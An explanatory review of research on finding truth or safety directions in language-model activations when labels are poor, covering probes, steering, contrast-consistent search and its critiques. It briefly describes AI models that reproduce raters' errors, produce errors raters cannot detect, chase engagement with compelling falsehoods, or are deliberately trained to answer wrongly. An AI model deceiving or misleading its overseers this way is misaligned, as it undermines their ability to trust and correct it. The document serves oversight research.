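# Can Finding Directions in a Model's Representations Make Up for Poor Labels?

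## Labels, weak oversight and directions inside a language model

Developers train AI systems on labels, which are judgments by people or other models about whether an answer is true or a program is safe. Some of these judgments are wrong, and a model trained on them can learn the mistakes. One proposed remedy is to examine the model's internal representations without changing the model. A language model turns each text it reads into long lists of numbers, and for some concepts those numbers shift in a consistent direction when the concept is present. If truth or safety has such a direction, researchers might find it with few labels, rough labels or none, and so make up for unreliable supervision.

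Code review shows how supervision can go wrong. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. Every copy had the same basic flaw, which was that the program didn't properly check what users typed. One version put the input straight into a database query, which permits SQL injection, an attack that textbooks cover. The other accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could enter a negative number and profit from it. Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 52 caught the flaw, compared with 14 of the 66 who reviewed the second. The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again, but 45 of the 66 reviewers of the second version still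 didn't find it.

If these reviews became training labels, most code with an unchecked quantity would be wrongly labeled "safe", for the same reason each time. A model trained on these labels could learn which code is safe, but it could also learn which code reviewers let through, and that rule fits the labels better. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a model that imitates people may reproduce their errors, and a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect.

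Standard collections of labelled code also contain the opposite error, where code labelled vulnerable is not. *VulValidate* (2026), a paper on checking such labels by running the code, cites an audit of 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three widely used datasets. Only 39, 47 and 65 of the 100 had a vulnerability.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an update to a token's vector from that vector and those of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the vector. The vector at a given layer is called the activation. In models with around ten billion weights, an activation has several thousand entries. Researchers often use the activation at the last token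 because by then the model has processed the whole text.

A direction is another vector with the same number of entries, along which a concept such as truth is supposed to vary. Researchers score an activation for the concept by taking its dot product with the direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to read off the concept, while keeping the model fixed. Probes are usually linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compare it with a threshold.

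The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a weighted sum of a model's activations is often enough to detect a concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to word vectors in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The survey also covers a network trained on records of the board game Othello. The network represented the board linearly, but in terms the researchers did not try first. They first trained linear probes on its activations to tell black stones from white, which gave 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When they trained the probes to tell "my stone" from "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

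Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, use a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction to show that the training objective and the built-in tendencies of gradient descent together favour linear representations. Lee and colleagues point out, however, that the theory covers only the final layer, while probes tend to work best in the middle layers. Some models also represent some concepts non-linearly, for example by arranging the days of the week in a circle. Linearity therefore needs to be checked for each concept, including truth, and for each model, layer and dataset.

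### Three uses for one set of labels

A team with a thousand labelled code snippets would usually fine-tune the model on them. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights in small steps so that its outputs fit the labels better. The team can adjust all of the weights or only a small part of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to train fewer parameters, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a compact correction to add to them.

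The team could also freeze the model, collect its activations on the thousand snippets and fit a probe. One recipe for the direction needs no gradient descent at all. It is the difference of means:

w = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

Here "positive" stands for the activations of snippets labelled unsafe and "negative" for those labelled safe. If activations had only two entries, and the unsafe snippets averaged (4, 1) and the safe ones (1, 1), then w would be (3, 0). A new snippet with activation (3, 7) would score 9, and one with activation (1, 7) would score 3. The second entry doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average on it.

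A third use of the same vector is steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. An activation h becomes h + αw, where α sets the strength. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that when every negative activation is shifted by the same vector, the average difference between positive and negative examples brings them closest to their positive counterparts in mean squared distance. This follows because an average minimizes squared error, and it concerns distances between activations, which are not quite the same as good behaviour. In their tests on seven behaviours with multiple-choice questions, though, the difference of means beat directions from a trained classifier and from principal component analysis (a method that finds the line of greatest variation)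 every time.

Fine-tuning can change billions of parameters, while a direction has only a few thousand numbers, so a direction is less able to fit individual labeling mistakes. It is also less able to learn anything the model does not already represent. How well a direction resists labeling mistakes depends on the method used to find it. With a thousand examples and several thousand entries per activation, a trained linear probe can usually fit every label exactly, including the wrong ones. A difference of means cannot do this, because each label affects the direction only through an average.

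### Random and systematic error

Whether averaging helps depends on the kind of error. An error is random if its probability, given the true answer, does not depend on the content of the example. For example, a reviewer who knows the right answer might hit the wrong key on one snippet in twenty, for database code and payroll code alike. Random errors can still be more common for one true answer than for the other. A reviewer who misses a tenth of all unsafe snippets, whatever they contain, and never flags a safe one is also making random errors.

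A systematic error follows a pattern in the examples. The reviewers who passed the unchecked quantity made one, and a rater who approves whatever sounds confident makes one too. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately build such errors into their datasets. In one dataset, the wrong labels mark a sentence as contradicting another whenever it contains a word like "not" or "never".

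Errors in real security labels seem closer to the systematic kind. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) compares the vulnerabilities known at one release of the Firefox browser with those discovered over the next two years. The later discoveries did not appear to be randomly distributed across the source files, and most of the wrong labels were on files marked safe. The paper offers this pattern as a conjecture based on the observed labels, but the pattern is consistent with what the code reviewers did.

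### Weak supervisors, and how researchers score what a model learns from them

Work on this problem is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks where human judgment is unreliable or expensive. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) gives the example of labeling programs as secure or subtly insecure. Good labels would be extremely expensive, especially when AI-written software looks unlike the software in which people have found vulnerabilities before. Teams can instead afford weak labels, which come from a supervisor less able or less reliable than the task requires.

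A strong model trained on weak labels sometimes performs better than the supervisor that produced them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, named this effect and introduced a way to study it. Nobody can yet observe people supervising a model that is far more capable than they are at everything, so the researchers used a small model as the supervisor instead. They trained it on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The small model's errors depend on the example, which the researchers consider much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

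AUROC, one of two measures that recur in this literature, is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If a probe for unsafe code has an AUROC of 0.9, it scores a random unsafe snippet above a random safe one nine times in ten. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to score safe snippets above unsafe ones.

Performance gap recovered, or PGR, places a method between a weak baseline and a ceiling trained on true labels:

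PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make systematic errors when it names Bob. On hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's labels reached an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, barely above guessing, and a probe trained on true labels reached 0.87. Their best probing method scored about 0.785, which gives a PGR of roughly (0.785 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.255 / 0.34 = 0.75.

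Performance gap recovered (PGR) becomes meaningless when the baseline and ceiling are nearly equal. On one dataset both were 0.64, and one method had a PGR of −23.80. Computing PGR also requires true labels, so nearly all the evidence comes from tasks where the answers are already known.

### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

A probe that scores well shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the model uses that information to produce an answer. Lee and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate the two claims. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study of tool-calling agents in which the model failed to act even though a probe reached an AUROC of 99 per cent.

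*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured detection and steering on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. For detection, the difference of means had the highest average AUROC, 0.942, compared with 0.940 for a trained linear probe. For steering, another model graded the outputs from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
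|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three variants) | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |

Directions did much worse than the other methods at changing behaviour. They did best at detection, but that result is somewhat less impressive because a classifier using only word counts, with no access to the model's internals, scored 0.914. The training labels were accurate by design, so the table does not show which method works best with bad labels.

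The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for steering. For example, one entry of the activation might rise with both unsafe code and long code, while a second rises with length alone. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives the cleanest reading of danger because it cancels length. But if safe and unsafe snippets are equally long on average, their average activations differ only in the first entry, so the difference of means points along that entry alone. Steering with the reading direction would also push the second entry down, as though the snippet had become shorter, which does not help.

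Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between these two extremes in three models. The best directions for detecting a concept had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker then steered the models with each direction, setting the strength so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best detection direction moved the models towards true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as far as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, so how much worse the best detection direction steers depends on the concept.

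It looks possible to close some of the gap. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that confining probes to directions that strongly affect the model's later computation improved steering substantially, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent.

A direction that detects suspicious code well is enough for a team that only wants to flag such code for a second look. But a high AUROC is weak evidence that steering along the same direction will stop the model from writing unsafe code.

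### Three views

Burns and colleagues argued in 2022 that truth has a logical structure which few other features share, so searching for this structure, a method they call contrast-consistent search, can find a truth direction without any labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, reply that such a search finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which could as easily be the opinion of a character in the prompt as truth. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI hoped to use fine-tuning instead, reasoning that a strong model already represents the task well, so even flawed labels may be enough to bring out what it can do.

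Experiments could test much of this disagreement. They could show whether the mistakes in real labels cancel out when activations are averaged or skew the resulting direction. They could also compare the accuracy of a direction and a fine-tuned model given the same wrong labels. Further experiments could test whether a direction found on questions people can check still works on questions they can't and, where it does, how much it adds to oversight that already uses human reviewers and fine-tuned models.

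## The case for finding truth without trustworthy labels

If labels teach a model human mistakes, one response is to stop using them, as Burns and colleagues proposed. They argue that a model represents whether a text is true because this helps it predict what comes next, and that truth satisfies logical constraints that few other features satisfy. Searching for a direction that satisfies those constraints should therefore find truth without any labelled examples.

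### Why a model might represent truth

The mistakes come from the training objective, so a more capable model would not fix them. It would only predict the code reviewers' approval more accurately. Other objectives can cause the same problem. Burns and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns to maximise engagement and ends up writing compelling falsehoods.

The claim that prediction leads to a representation of truth has gained some direct support since 2022. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that false statements tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked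 whether each event happened. About 2.1 per cent of the mentions were of events marked as certainly not having happened. If these mentions were spread at random across the articles, two mentions from the same article would both be of this kind 0.044 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09 per cent. This is indirect evidence that false statements appear together, since an article can truthfully report that something did not happen.

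They then trained small models on sequences made of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that can tell from the first attribute which kind of sequence it has will predict the second attribute better. If a share ρ of the sequences is true and there are very many possible attributes, the saving in bits is:

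H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Learning whether a sequence is true provides, on average, 1 bit of information when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. A truth direction still appeared at 99 per cent. The models memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training data, and a linear separation between true and false emerged abruptly after around 7,500.

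Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, behaved as the theory predicts. The correct ending to a statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true statements from false ones with over 95 per cent accuracy in the middle and last layers. Steering with the difference of means tended to make the correct ending more probable, even after false sentences.

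In the small models, though, "true" meant whichever attribute usually accompanied a subject in the training data. If most writers share a misconception, a model could learn the same kind of direction with the misconception on the "true" side. The experiments therefore support the existence of a truth-like direction but don't show that it is free of human error. Burns and colleagues add the condition that the model must evaluate whether a text is true while reading it, and they say it is unclear when this happens.

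The logical constraint they use is negation. A clear-cut question can't have both "Yes" and "No" as its correct answer, so a truth feature should be high for one answer and low for the other. We wouldn't expect most features to behave this way. The topic of a question, for example, stays the same whichever answer follows.

However, language models do not always handle negation well. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on prompts and their negated versions. The models changed their answers only 28.9 to 62.6 per cent of the time. These results concern outputs, and activations may contain information that outputs do not reflect. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model's internal representation of truth always flips when a statement is negated.

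### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns this argument into a procedure. Researchers take a set of yes-no questions and write each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to form a contrast pair. For the question "Is 22+59=237?", the text ending in "No" is the true one, but CCS does not use that fact. The researchers run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token of each.

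The two activations differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because the texts end in different words. To remove the effect of the words, the researchers average the activations of all the texts ending in "Yes" and subtract this average from each one. They do the same for the texts ending in "No". Suppose activations had only two entries, and the "Yes" texts averaged (5, 2) and the "No" texts (1, 2). If the activations for the arithmetic question were (5, 0.5) for "Yes" and (1, 4) for "No", subtraction would leave (0, −1.5) and (0, 2).

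A linear probe then converts each activation x into a probability that the text is true. It takes the dot product of x with a direction θ, adds a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ·x + b)))

With θ = (0, 1) and b = 0, the "Yes" text gets a probability p⁺ of 0.182 and the "No" text gets a probability p⁻ of 0.881.

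Training looks for values of θ and b that minimize the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs. The consistency loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² = (0.182 − 0.119)² = 0.004

The confidence loss is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero:

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)² = 0.182² = 0.033

The total loss for this pair is 0.037. CCS needs both penalties because a useless probe can minimize either one alone. Giving every text a probability of 0.5 removes the consistency loss but leaves a confidence loss of 0.25, while giving every text a probability of 0 removes the confidence loss but leaves a consistency loss of 1. A probe that gives every text the same probability has its lowest total loss, 0.2, when that probability is 0.4, so a probe can do better only by giving the two texts in a pair different probabilities.

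The researchers train the probe by gradient descent from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is correct:

½ (p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)) = ½ (0.182 + 0.119) = 0.15

This is below 0.5, so the answer is "No", which is right.

### Early results on old models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models from about 2019 to 2021, which are far weaker than current ones. They used ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, completing stories and answering questions about a passage. For each dataset, they used up to 1,000 examples and about nine wordings of the prompt.

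They compared CCS with zero-shot answers, where the model sees no examples and its answer is the one it gives the higher probability. Some models lean towards one answer whatever the question, so the researchers calibrated these answers by moving the threshold until half fell on each side. As a ceiling, they also trained a linear probe on the true labels by logistic regression. The table shows the accuracy of these methods, in per cent, for five of the models, and includes a simpler method that uses the top principal component.

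| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Logistic regression on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The researchers left the sixth model, T0, out of the average because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. On average, CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot answers and the ceiling (4.0 of 16.5 points). Much of this gain came from T5, and without it the average gain would be less than two points.

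A four-point gain is small, but Burns and colleagues were mainly trying to show that activations contain usable information about truth that doesn't depend on the model's outputs. In one test, they used a version of DeBERTa whose outputs were not very informative about the question. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, against 71.6 per cent for answers based on those outputs. The direction also carried over between tasks. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. However, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on one task can fail to generalize, depending on the layer, the instructions and the difficulty of the task.

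Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. This may be a case of a model having the right answer internally and giving the wrong one, but most of the other models barely reacted to the absurd answers. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the unusual format, rather than the falsehoods, may have lowered accuracy. CCS also stayed accurate only on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the text. On activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent. Models trained to give wrong answers, like those of Mallen and colleagues, provide a stronger test.

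GPT-J is the only one of the six that works like today's chatbots, which write text one token at a time, and CCS did worst on it. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, investigated this weakness and improved performance on such models. Results on Llama 2 7B, a somewhat newer model of this kind, vary greatly by dataset. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, report 99 per cent accuracy on simple statements about cities, but only 59 per cent on COPA, which asks about cause and effect, and 54 per cent on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another.

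### A simpler method does almost as well

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency or confidence loss. It starts from the same contrast pairs, subtracts the same averages, and takes the difference between the two activations in each pair. For the arithmetic question, this difference is (0, −1.5) − (0, 2) = (0, −3.5). A question whose correct answer is "Yes" might give (0, 3). The method then finds the top principal component of these differences, the line along which they vary most, and answers each question based on which side of zero its difference falls along that line.

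This method averaged 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.2 for CCS, so it keeps about 95 per cent of CCS's lead over guessing. Most of the performance seems to come from the contrast pairs, and the special loss function seems to add little. When two texts differ only in their answer, the largest remaining difference between their activations is often related to truth, and a standard statistical method can find it.

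The logical constraint does not disappear entirely, though. If a and b are the scores of the two texts in a pair, then:

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The variance of the difference is large when the scores are spread far from their average, which resembles confidence. It is also large when a is high while b is low, which resembles consistency. So choosing the top principal component partly favors the same properties as minimizing the CCS loss. But this holds for any feature that takes opposite values within a pair, and Farquhar and colleagues later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss too.

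Schouten and Bloem removed each of the two losses in turn on five datasets where CCS worked well. With only the confidence loss, average accuracy was 81 to 100 per cent. With only the consistency loss, it was 60 to 70 per cent. The consistency loss does worse alone because any direction along which the activations hardly vary will give every text a probability near 0.5, and these probabilities add up to 1 without meaning anything. The confidence loss steers the search away from such directions and towards those with a lot of variation.

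Consistency appears to help when truth is not the largest difference within the pairs. Schouten and Bloem also took activations at the full stop after the answer. On three datasets, the top principal component was then close to guessing, at 51 to 56 per cent accuracy, while CCS typically scored 92 to 98. The second or fourth component represented truth instead. Schouten and Bloem propose looking for directions where the two activations in a pair cancel out unusually well relative to how much activations vary along that direction. This method matches CCS's accuracy on most datasets and does not depend on a random starting point.

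So the logical constraint can be useful, but it is far from sufficient. It works best when the pairs are well made and the truth feature is strong, and simpler methods usually work then too.

### Random probes and the many directions that track truth

Random guessing may also be too low a baseline. CCS does not determine which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy. No probe can score below 50 per cent under this rule, and even a probe with random weights will often score well above it. On some easy datasets, random probes average about 75 per cent.

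CCS's lead over random probes is narrower on harder questions. *CCS on compound sentences* tested Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. CCS reached 75.9 per cent on both models, compared with 60.2 and 65.4 per cent for random probes. Logistic regression on true labels reached about 98 per cent, so the activations contained much more information about the correct answers than CCS found.

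The success of random probes suggests that many directions are correlated with truth. On UnifiedQA, running CCS twenty times, each time requiring a direction at right angles to all the previous ones, loses only a little accuracy. If logical constraints identified a unique truth direction, the later runs should fail. By contrast, removing just the difference-of-means direction, which requires labels to compute, reduces both CCS and supervised probes to about chance.

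CCS probes do not always satisfy the constraints on new questions, either. Their loss on questions outside the training set is sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than answering 0.4 every time, even when their accuracy is high. This can happen when a probe is confidently wrong about one text in a pair but even more confident about the other, so that averaging the two still gives the right answer. In such cases, the probe's accuracy can't come from a feature that obeys negation.

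Defenders of the approach can reasonably reply that going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy removes four fifths of the errors, so CCS can be much better than a random probe even where random probes do well. And if twenty directions sort statements in almost the same way, it makes little difference which one the search finds. The choice matters only for statements that the directions classify differently, and the worry is that these will include the ones people can't check.

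One hope is that a model has only a few truth-like features, which we could tell apart with further tests. For example, on a question beyond human knowledge, a feature for "what people would say" should give a probability near 50%, while a feature for the model's own assessment might give one near 0% or 100%. This test would fail where people are confident and wrong, which is also where labels are most harmful.

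### Labels that fit together

More recent work keeps the idea of using consistency in place of labels but gives up on finding a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a team that includes Burns, have the model label the examples itself and then fine-tune it on the result. Their method searches for a set of labels with a high score:

score = α × predictability − contradictions

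Predictability measures the probability the model assigns to each label given all the other labelled examples, and α sets its weight. Contradictions are pairs of labels that break a simple rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then labels one example at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it sometimes accepts a worse score to avoid getting stuck.

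This worked as well as training on true labels for judging maths solutions and for TruthfulQA. For choosing the better of two chatbot replies, it worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

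These results are much stronger practical evidence for label-free supervision than the original CCS experiments. But logic is again secondary, mainly ruling out trivial solutions such as giving every example the same label. Predictability does most to determine which concept the labels follow. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing. It can only find concepts that the model already associates with the task, so it cannot discover what an unusual user wants.

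### Where human knowledge still enters

CCS uses no labels during training, but people still have to choose questions with two mutually exclusive answers. This is easier for questions like "Are cats mammals?" than for ones like "Is this program well designed?" The original tests also used questions from standard datasets, whose answers people already knew.

People also write the pairs, and the two texts in a pair can differ in more than truth. Schouten and Bloem examined why CCS did so badly on COPA. The strongest contrasting feature was whether the proposed cause or effect was pleasant, with "His guests were gracious" at one end of the scale and "His guests went hungry" at the other. The second-strongest feature predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time, but recognizing it as truth required labels.

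Balanced data is another source of hidden supervision. Burns and colleagues selected examples so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires knowing the answers. Balance matters because the method subtracts each group's average. Suppose true texts score 1 on a truth feature and false ones score −1. With balanced questions, each group averages 0 and subtraction changes nothing. But if "Yes" is correct nine times out of ten, the "Yes" texts average 0.8. After subtraction, the true ones score only 0.2 and the false ones −1.8, so a little noise can push a true text below zero. A team checking real code for rare flaws would face this problem, and it couldn't balance its data without first finding many of the flaws.

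Finally, someone has to decide which end of the direction means "true". Reversing the direction in the arithmetic example, to θ = (0, −1), gives p⁺ = 0.818 and p⁻ = 0.119. The total loss falls to 0.018, but the probe now wrongly answers "Yes". The wrong answer happens to have the lower loss in this example, but in general the loss can't reliably identify the right end. The choice is only one bit, so a few questions with known answers should settle it, provided that the same end also means "true" on questions nobody can check.

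Burns and colleagues suggest a way to tell which end of a probe means "true" without using any labels. If the probe places statements A and B at opposite ends, one must be true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false. The probe's "false" end is therefore the one where it places the combined statement. Bashkansky and colleagues used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

The trick requires a direction that works on combined statements as well as simple ones. In *CCS on compound sentences*, probes trained on simple answers were about 75 per cent accurate on "and" sentences in both Llama models, against 57 to 58 per cent for random probes. On "or" sentences they were only 61 to 64 per cent accurate. Accuracy of 75 per cent could be enough to determine one bit by majority vote over many "and" sentences, as long as the probe's mistakes are not all biased in the same direction.

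## The case that unlabelled search finds the most prominent feature

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on truth having a logical structure that few other features share. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that any yes-or-no property of a question has the same structure once researchers write the question as a contrast pair. If so, the CCS losses don't favour what the model knows over any other such property, and the search will find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. On the datasets of Burns and colleagues, that feature was often truth. But prominence depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the choice of questions, so truth may not be the most prominent feature in other cases.

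### Two theorems about the loss

Let h(q) be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q, such as 1 if the question mentions an animal. The first theorem concerns a probe that gives the "Yes" text of each pair the probability p⁺ = h(q) and the "No" text the probability p⁻ = 1 − h(q). Writing h for h(q), its losses are:

consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

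The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe's answer is ½ (h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h, so it answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", since both mention an animal. A perfect truth probe could at best match this probe's loss.

The second theorem extends this to probes that give intermediate probabilities. Wherever a probe's answer differs from that of an arbitrary rule, replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ flips the answer without changing the loss. So every probe, including one that tracks truth, has a counterpart with equal loss that follows the rule. The proof uses a corrected confidence loss that also treats probabilities near 1 as confident. The original treats only those near 0 as confident, which is why reversing the direction in the arithmetic example changed the loss.

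Both theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. CCS uses linear probes, and there is probably no direction for whether a question has an even number of letters. This restriction rules out little on the training data, because with 1,000 pairs and 4,000 entries per activation, a linear probe can usually produce any set of answers, even random ones. But a probe that has only memorized random answers will fail on new questions. To work on those, it needs a feature that the model represents, and experiments are needed to determine which of those features CCS finds.

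Schouten and Bloem measured how strongly the confidence loss pulls CCS towards prominent features. On film reviews, probes trained with only this loss had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the top principal component of the activations, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles. Probes trained with only the consistency loss pointed almost entirely away from the top components.

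### Random words and film reviews

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They ran CCS from 50 random starting points. They also ran two methods that ignore the logical constraints. One uses the top principal component of the differences within pairs, and the other, k-means, sorts those differences into two clusters.

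In the first experiment, the models read film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, all three unlabelled methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The principal component and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many of the CCS runs did so perfectly.

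This result is puzzling at first because CCS looks for something that differs between the two texts in a pair, but both texts end with the same random word. To explain it, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model may represent two features and also their combination, which has a separate direction. In the table below, each feature is +1 or −1, and the combination is their product.

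| End of text | Label | Random word | Label × word |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Subtracting the averages of the "positive" and "negative" texts sets the label column to zero but leaves the last column unchanged, because that column averages zero in each group. A probe along the last column gives opposite answers within every pair, as the constraints require, and its answer for each review depends only on the random word. In this task, a text is true when its label matches the sentiment of the review, so truth is also a product, label × sentiment. Both products satisfy the constraints equally well, so the search finds the more prominent one.

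The methods did not fail in every case. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, the principal component and k-means still did well on Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the random word. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant. Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 CCS runs, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss, so we can't infer from the share of failed runs how often the original procedure would fail.

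### A character's opinion

Unlike a stray "Banana", opinions often appear in real prompts. In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees. The researchers chose her verdict on each review at random and included it in the prompt. The unlabelled methods mostly predicted Alice's verdict rather than the sentiment of the review. Stating the verdict once was enough to produce this effect with Chinchilla and T5-11B, but with T5-FLAN-XXL it took several mentions.

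Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected something simpler than Alice's beliefs. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's verdict and again in the final label, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the two words match. Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect. On Mistral 7B, when the prompt included Alice's verdict, most CCS probes predicted the sentiment no better than chance, but only a few had learned the verdict instead. On other models, the probes often did follow Alice, though less than Farquhar and colleagues reported.

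A third experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and half the texts were about companies. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who avoids the answer "company", with examples of her doing so. On Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right topic, and results on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate throughout. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

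Even the CCS result on Chinchilla is open to interpretation. Each text ended with a claim that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". The prompt states that Alice will avoid the right answer, so the probes that tracked her answer were arguably right about whether that claim was true. Without labels, only the wording of the text can indicate which question the researchers meant.

### The wording of the prompt

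The most realistic experiment by Farquhar and colleagues added no distraction. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and compared three prompts. The first was plain, the second introduced a careful Professor Smith with instructions to read each question literally and not fall for myths, and the third kept most of those instructions but removed the professor. On Chinchilla, the unlabelled methods did poorly with the plain prompt and better with the other two. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance.

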